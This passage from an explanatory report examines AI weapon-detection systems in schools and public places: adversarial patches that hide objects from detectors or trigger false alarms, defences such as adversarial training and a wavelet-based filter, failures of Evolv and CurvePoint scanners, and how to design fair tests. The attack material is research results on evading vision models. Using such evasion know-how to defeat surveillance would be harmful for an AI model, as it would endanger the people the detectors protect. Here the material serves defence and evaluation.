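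Getting a detector to report any object at all was much easier. Some of these errors may have had little to do with the pattern's misleading design. The detectors often labelled round patches as frisbees or doughnuts and square ones as televisions or books, and they labelled both as kites, so they were probably reacting in part to the patch as a brightly coloured card.

### When the model is unknown

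Vendors of weapon detection software don't publish their models, so an outsider would normally depend on transfer, meaning that a pattern made to mislead one model also misleads another. Results range from almost no transfer to almost complete transfer.

The 2023 survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* cites a patch built against YOLO that cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 75.10 to 1.72, but Schack and colleagues note that this patch was initially tested only on digital images. They describe their own patches as not transferable at all.

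The broadest comparison is also digital. In *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2024) made 280 patches and tested them on 28 detectors, using pictures of people. Many patches caused substantial losses on detectors with a different design from the one they were made for, but others transferred badly. Larger versions of the more recent detectors were least affected. The paper shows the losses in a colour-coded grid, without exact figures, so they are hard to compare with the results from photographs. On the more varied of its two image collections, plain grey squares also lowered the scores noticeably, so covering part of a person accounts for some of the loss.

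All 28 detectors were trained on the same dataset, COCO. Bayer and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that attacks transfer better between models whose training data overlap. Many weapon detectors share COCO and a few public gun datasets as training data, so keeping a model secret protects it less than it might seem to. A vendor's detector that is also trained on a large private dataset is probably harder to attack from outside, but none of these studies tested that.

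Patches also go out of date. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) tested 11 newer detectors on photographs of people wearing shirts with patterns designed to fool older ones. The newer detectors found 95% to 100% of those people. A software update could make an attacker's pattern useless, and the attacker would have no way of knowing before being detected.

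The test most similar to detecting a weapon on CCTV may be the one in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025). It used snacks and fruit, small objects that people pick up, in a mock shop with ordinary colour cameras. The paper reports that attacks can succeed even without direct access to the model. However, a shop's cameras have a much easier view of its goods than a car park camera has of a pistol, and a packet of snacks has a large printed surface.

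### Newer models

Such patterns can also mislead vision-language models. Liang and colleagues built a separate patch against each of the 11 models they tested, using full knowledge of that model, and added it digitally to pictures of people. To separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering someone up, they counted only the pictures in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey square.

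The patches succeeded in 18% to 78% of those pictures against the six object detectors and in 9% to 58% against the five small vision-language models. Because these ranges overlap so much, replacing a detector with a vision-language model does not guarantee better protection. The figures are close to the worst case for this kind of patch, since the attacker knew everything about the model and the patch did not have to be captured by a camera.

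Some patches worked less well on street scenes from a different collection, while others worked better. The attack success rate fell from 55% to 15% against one vision-language model but rose from 62% to 80% against one of the detectors. An unfamiliar scene is therefore not a reliable defence.

Most successful attacks on the ordinary detectors left no box, whereas some vision-language models still drew a box but put it in the wrong place. Liang and colleagues consider the misplaced box potentially more dangerous, because a robot that acts on it gets no sign that anything is wrong. For a weapon alarm, a missing box is probably more dangerous, because nobody would be prompted to check the picture. A box labelled "gun" in the wrong part of the picture would still send it to a reviewer, who might then see the real gun.

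### From people and snacks to guns

There appears to be no published physical test of an adversarial pattern against a CCTV gun or knife detector. Guesmi and colleagues reviewed 94 attacks on tasks that included recognising road signs, vehicles, faces and people, but they do not list weapon detection. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) concentrates on systems that detect and track people. Vendors may have run private tests, and an obscure study may exist, but for now any claim about how these patterns affect weapon detection is inferred from work on other objects.

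The inference has some support, because weapon detectors use the same kinds of network as the detectors in these studies, often the same YOLO models with different labels. Patches have worked against these networks on people, household objects and shop goods, and there is no obvious reason in principle why guns should be an exception.

The small size of a gun on CCTV is a serious obstacle to misleading the software with a pattern. An average handgun measures about 16 pixels in real crime footage, so the square around it contains only about 256 pixels, and a hand covers some of those. Compression usually works on small blocks of pixels, often 8 by 8, so the gun spans about two blocks and little of a detailed pattern would survive.

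A small gun also starts with a low confidence score, so a slight reduction might bring it below the threshold. But a detector may well miss that gun even without a pattern. A pattern can make the most difference when the weapon is large and sharp in the picture, which is also when a bystander is most likely to notice it. Braunegg and colleagues add that patterns that work in real conditions tend to be more conspicuous to people.

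Video also gives the defender repeated chances to detect a weapon. Dela Cruz and colleagues argue that hiding something from a detector in one frame may matter little if the system finds it in the next. Suppose a pattern hides a gun in 80% of frames, and the gun is in view for 30 frames. If the frames were independent, the chance of hiding it in all of them would be 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%. Neighbouring frames are similar, so the true chance would be higher. A system that requires several detections in a row also loses part of this advantage.

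On this evidence, a special pattern is a less pressing worry for most sites than a coat, a bad camera angle or a hand around the grip, which need no expertise and work on every model.

### Harmless objects that set off the alarm

The same weakness can also be used to make software report a weapon that isn't there. The turtle is an example, although the classifier that called it a rifle was not connected to an alarm. Roke, a British technology company, says that while assessing the risks to video surveillance and similar systems, it made printed patterns that caused false positives in image classifiers. It gives no success rates, and its examples involve animals and an ambulance, not weapons.

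In the volunteers' photographs, patches made the detectors report the intended object at most 17% of the time. The rate may be higher for a weapon detector. The detectors in that study had dozens of labels, so a false detection was usually of the wrong object. If the only labels are "gun" and "knife", any false detection is of a weapon. But a detector trained to treat phones, bags and other everyday objects as background might not respond to the pattern at all. Without a test, it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

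Human review protects better against patterns meant to cause a false alarm than against those meant to hide a gun. A hidden gun raises no alert for anyone to review, while a false alarm has to pass every check before it brings the police, including a person who can see that the object is a turtle and not a rifle. This only works if the reviewer looks carefully. Vendors' reviewers failed to stop false alarms over crisps at Kenwood High School and a clarinet in Florida, though neither case involved a pattern made to mislead anyone.

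Whether a false alarm is accidental or deliberate makes no difference to the person holding the object, because armed officers arrive expecting a gun. A deliberate one may be worse in one respect, since the person in danger may not be the one who planned it and may have no idea why the police have come.

An attacker could also use false detections to do harm even if the police never respond. Dela Cruz and colleagues warn that they can flood a surveillance system or distract its operators. At 10 seconds per check, 1,000 extra flags a day would take a reviewer nearly three hours.

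## Defences, other sensors and honest tests

No single defence covers every way a weapon detector can fail. Some help with poor pictures, some with printed patterns and some with bad camera angles, but almost none help with a well-disguised weapon.

### Training on altered images

Developers can prepare a detector for bad cameras by also training it on darkened, blurred or noisy copies of its training pictures. This should reduce failures like the one Corral-Sanz et al. found, in which random black and white pixels made the detector miss most of the guns. It offers less protection against a pattern designed to fool the detector, because designed changes shift the detector's score much further than random ones of the same size.

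Adversarial training deals with designed changes. At each step, a program searches for the small change to a picture that misleads the detector most. The detector then trains on the changed picture with the correct answer. In symbols, training looks for weights w that minimise the average of

max L(f(w; xᵢ + δ), yᵢ), where no pixel in δ exceeds ε

Here δ is the change to the picture, and ε limits its size. Zhang and colleagues used a Faster R-CNN detector trained with ε = 8/255, so no pixel value changed by more than 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

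Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures. An adversarially trained YOLOv8 had an average precision of 66 for people in unaltered photographs, compared with 96 for Faster R-CNN. The researchers had already replaced part of YOLOv8's network because the original version lost too much accuracy. Many weapon detectors are YOLO models, so their developers might face the same problem.

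### Filtering out the pattern

A printed patch can change its pixels by far more than 8 steps. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a filter that blurs suspicious areas before detection. They had noticed that misleading patterns contain much stronger contrast than ordinary parts of a photograph, at almost every scale from fine to coarse. Their filter, Adversarial Spectrum Defense, measures this contrast with a discrete wavelet transform:

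1. Convert the picture to greyscale and measure how much the brightness varies within each block of 2 by 2 pixels.
2. Combine each block into one pixel and repeat on the smaller picture, for up to three scales.
3. At each scale, average the variation over neighbouring blocks and mark the areas above a threshold.
4. Blur the marked areas and run the adversarially trained detector.
5. Do this with zero, one, two and three scales, then pool the boxes from all four versions and remove duplicates.

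For a block with pixels a and b above c and d, the variation F combines three differences:

h = ½(b + d − a − c), v = ½(c + d − a − b), g = ½(a + d − b − c)

F = √(h² + v² + g²)

A uniform block gives 0. A block with two pixels of 0.3 on the left and two of 0.7 on the right gives 0.4. If a single edge like this runs through three of nine neighbouring blocks, the average is 0.13, below the finest-scale threshold of 0.17, so the filter does not blur the edge. A busy pattern that fills all nine blocks averages 0.4, so the filter blurs it.

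The table gives Faster R-CNN's AP for people at an IoU of 0.5. The attacks were digital, and the attacker knew everything about the detector and the filter.

| Defence | No attack | Patch | Larger patch on a T-shirt | Patterned clothing | Camouflage clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.0 | 8.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Adversarial training | 96.0 | 55.5 | 9.6 | 29.1 | 39.6 |
| Filter | 96.3 | 58.8 | 60.2 | 15.9 | 4.7 |
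| Both | 96.1 | 88.0 | 62.0 | 70.1 | 54.6 |

The combination averaged 68.7 across the four attacks, about 22 points more than the best earlier filter with the same training. NAPGuard, an earlier filter that uses a network trained to find patches, did well against the ordinary patch (82.1) but scored 27.6 against patterned clothing, slightly worse than adversarial training alone.

Many defences look good only because nobody tried to get around them. Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of designing a patch to defeat their own defence. One used low-contrast patterns that the filter would not mark, and it worked best against the filter alone. None of the three got the combined defence below 88.0. The researchers also argue mathematically that a pattern too faint for the filter must be small enough for adversarial training to handle. However, their proof shows only the converse, that small pixel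 changes give small values of F, so the evidence for the defence comes from the attacks they tried.

The physical test was much easier. It used videos of six people, indoors and outdoors, wearing clothes that were designed to mislead an undefended detector, without knowledge of the combined defence. The combined defence scored 100, but adversarial training alone scored 99 to 100.

By the paper's own figures, the new filter averaged 57.8, less than 5 points above the best earlier filter's 53.1. The paper claims a 10-point improvement over earlier methods with YOLOv8, but that is the gain over adversarial training alone.

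All these tests measured the detection of people, and gun detection would be harder to protect. At the coarsest scale, each block covers 8 by 8 pixels. An average handgun in real crime footage spans about two blocks, so the filter might blur the gun along with the pattern. Pooling the boxes from all four versions helps, because one version is unfiltered. But it also keeps any false box that a pattern creates in that version, so the design probably does little against patterns meant to cause a false alarm.

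It is also slower, taking 56.8 milliseconds per picture instead of 22.5, which would cut the number of frames a graphics card can check each second from 44 to about 18.

### More views and unknown objects

Combining frames can recover a gun that the software briefly loses, and body pose helps when a hand covers most of the weapon. Neither helps much against a disguise that looks harmless from every side.

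A second camera helps with bad angles. Suppose two cameras each detect 70% of the guns that pass, and their misses are independent. If either can raise an alert, they detect 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 91%, but the site also gets the false alarms from both. If both have to agree, they detect only 49%. Real misses are rarely independent because the same conditions, such as a dark corridor, can affect both cameras. The gain would therefore usually be smaller.

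Treating unfamiliar objects as anomalies helps detect weapons of unusual shape but raises more false alarms. A disguised weapon might still go undetected because it resembles something the software recognises.

### Metal and body heat

A disguise changes how an object looks on camera, but not how much metal it contains or how much body heat it blocks. A sensor that measures metal or heat can therefore tell apart two objects that look identical on camera, if they differ in what it measures. For example, a sensor that measures metal can distinguish a steel pistol from a plastic toy, but may not distinguish a knife from a steel ruler.

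Antioch High School had no metal detectors. Critics of the district's security, including a former school board member, told Undark that detectors would probably have found the gun. A traditional detector costs between a few hundred dollars and $10,000, but staffing and time are a larger burden. An official at Chartiers Valley, a Pennsylvania school district, told TribLive that about 1,000 high school students arrive through one or two entrances within 20 to 25 minutes. Even with two entrances and 25 minutes, each entrance has only three seconds per student, and every alarm requires some kind of search.

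Thermal imaging can check people from a distance. The Home Office's *New technology to detect knives in public places* announced a five-day police trial at Stratford station in London in September 2019, with about £40,000 in funding. Objects under clothing block the body's heat, so the equipment, made by the British company Thruvision, can reveal them from up to 30 feet away. According to UKAuthority, the equipment works at a lower frequency than ordinary infrared cameras.

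The picture shows an object's size, shape and position, and a police officer has to judge what it is. Phones and wallets also block heat, so officers must tell them from weapons with less detail than an ordinary camera provides. The Home Office published its announcement on the day the trial began, so it contains no detection or false alarm rates.

### The stabbing in Utica

Evolv, a Massachusetts company, markets its walk-through scanners as offering the security of a metal detector without the queue. Its Express scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of objects people carry (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). Evolv told Undark that it screens 850,000 people a day in more than 1,500 school buildings.

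Utica, New York, bought the scanners for 13 schools in March 2022. On 31 October that year, a student at Proctor High School stabbed an 18-year-old several times in a corridor. The BBC's *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* reports that the attacker had walked through the scanners and that the knife was more than 9 inches long. US regulators later gave its length as seven inches.

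People in Utica disagreed about the cause. Superintendent Brian Nolan said the district's investigation had found that the system "was not designed to detect knives". A school board member told the local radio station WOUR that the fault lay in the calibration and "not necessarily the machine". Both explanations could be partly right, because the scanner has a sensitivity setting that works much like a camera system's threshold. According to the US Federal Trade Commission, officials raised the sensitivity after the stabbing and got a false alarm rate of 50%. If that means half of all harmless entrants set off the alarm, a school of 1,000 students would have to search about 500 of them every morning.

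The high school replaced the scanners with ten metal detectors. Education Week (2023) reports that students took longer to get in but that administrators were more confident of finding knives. Nolan also said that a scanner at another school had missed a police officer's service weapon. The district couldn't afford to replace the scanners in its other 12 schools. Staff at those schools later found three more knives, all because somebody reported them.

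Evolv's scanners do find some weapons. NBC Chicago reports that they detected five knives in schools in Rockford, Illinois, but also repeatedly flagged laptops. Undark reports that police arrested a student in January 2025 after a loaded gun was found in his backpack at a school with the system. Evolv told ABC News that its scanners reliably find many kinds of threat, and it broadly denied the claims in the stabbing victim's lawsuit.

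### The FTC's case against Evolv

In November 2024, the FTC accused Evolv of making false claims, including that its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. The complaint, as quoted by the digital rights group EFF, calls the difference between Evolv's Express scanner and a metal detector "solely a marketing distinction", because Express detects only metallic objects.

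In 2023, Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting to find more knives. The company warned that the scanners would still miss some knives, would raise more false alarms and might need more staff. It also advised schools to add conveyor belts so that staff could divert harmless items by hand, which would remove much of the speed the schools had paid for.

The proposed settlement banned Evolv from misrepresenting its products' accuracy, speed and test results. It also required the company to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. A settlement is not a court finding, so the complaint's claims remain allegations. But Evolv's own warnings support the complaint's main claim, that a setting that finds more knives also flags more harmless objects.

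### A Wi-Fi detector in Pennsylvania

CurvePoint, a company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, uses Wi-Fi signals to look for weapons. Sensors near a school's entrance measure how people and the things they carry affect how the signals reflect, and software looks for changes that may indicate a weapon. In a press release, CurvePoint (2026) said it had built the system "specifically for real-world school settings" and announced a contract for four doors at another Pennsylvania high school.

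Eight months later, Hempfield Area High School switched its system off. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that the system had trouble telling weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, but the superintendent said it was "not near 95%".

CurvePoint's chief executive replied that Hempfield was a testing site, not an operational deployment, and blamed "environmental challenges" for the unreliable results. He said the company was not currently supporting any operational deployments. CBS News' *Hempfield Area School District delays rollout of AI weapon detection system* describes the decision as a delay to a launch planned for late September. The pilot failed, the launch never happened, and the district will get its money back.

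The 95% target was too low in any case. If 5% of 1,000 unarmed students set off the alarm, the school would have 50 false alarms every morning.

Hempfield kept its older walk-through detector, OpenGate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) quotes Philadelphia's school superintendent as saying that OpenGate detects weapons such as assault rifles but "is not designed to detect lesser threats, such as knives". A school that relies on it may need another way to find knives.

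### A fair test of a camera system

Blad (2026), in *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety*, reports that lawmakers in at least three US states were considering requiring weapons detection at the entrances of all public schools. Schools will need tests they can trust, so vendors shouldn't control them. According to Ferguson, the FTC alleged that Evolv helped design a test it advertised as "fully independent", worked with the testers to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at the testers' conferences.

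In a test of a camera system, the buyer or an outside laboratory should choose the cameras, and the vendor should not have trained the system on footage from them. The vendor can set up the system as it would for any customer, but should not change the software or threshold after that. Otherwise, the vendor could use a low threshold while testers count misses and a high one while they count false alarms.

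Actors then carry guns and knives past the cameras at different distances and in different light. Testers should report the results for guns and knives separately. The same actors should carry phones, umbrellas, tools, toys and musical instruments in the same way, so that the software can't score well by recognising the actors or how they walk. Using actors with different skin tones would also help answer the question about bias that the Kenwood investigation left open.

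The people who review alerts should not know when the test will happen, because they will look harder if they expect a gun. Police dispatchers must know, and a test controller must be able to stop every alert before it reaches armed officers. The weapons should be incapable of firing, and the building should be closed to the public, with volunteers as the crowd.

An authorised team with full knowledge of the system's defences should also try to defeat it, as Zhang and colleagues did with their own system. The report should present these results separately, because they show whether a determined person can get past the cameras, while the ordinary trials estimate how often the system misses a weapon when nobody is trying to fool it. The buyer and vendor need the details, but the public version should give only the overall result.

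Two numbers matter most:

- Misses per event. An event is one person carrying a weapon through the cameras' view, however many frames that takes. The system misses if no alert reaches the person who has to act within a set time, such as ten seconds.
- False alarms per camera-day. With 50 cameras running for 30 days, there are 1,500 camera-days, so 3 false alarms give a rate of 0.002. The same rate across 7,000 cameras would mean 14 false alarms a day.

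Testers should report results from before and after human review, to show whether the software or the reviewers made the mistakes. They should also report how much of the building the cameras cover, which mattered at Antioch.

### What 30 trials can prove

Suppose a system detects the weapon in all 30 trials. It may still miss one weapon in ten, because a system with that miss rate has a 0.9³⁰, or 4%, chance of getting through 30 independent trials without a miss. To find the highest miss rate p that n perfect trials leave plausible at 95% confidence, solve:

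(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 trials, p is 9.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer for all but very small tests.

| Trials without a miss | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The first row matters because testers often divide their trials between conditions. If 30 trials cover six combinations of weapon and lighting equally, each combination gets only five, and a perfect score is weak evidence about any one of them. Repeating the same walk with the same actor adds little, because those trials are not independent. A single miss in 30 trials raises the upper limit on the miss rate to about 15%.

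Small tests are better at disproving a claim than at proving one. The BBC reports that Evolv's scanner missed 42% of large knives in 24 walk-throughs, or 10 knives. The true miss rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 63%, which is too wide a range for comparing scanners, but even 22% would disprove a claim to detect all weapons. Sports Litigation Alert's *FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies* describes a 2021 stadium test in which the scanners detected knives 58% of the time and missed two small handguns. That is also a 42% miss rate for knives, so the two reports may describe the same test.

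At ten minutes per trial, 300 trials with guns and 300 with knives would take 100 hours. That is a lot of work for one school but manageable for a state that is about to require detectors in every school. False alarms are much easier to measure because nobody has to stage anything. If 100 cameras run for 30 days without a false alarm, the true rate is probably below one per 1,000 camera-days, or about 7 a day in a district with 7,000 cameras.
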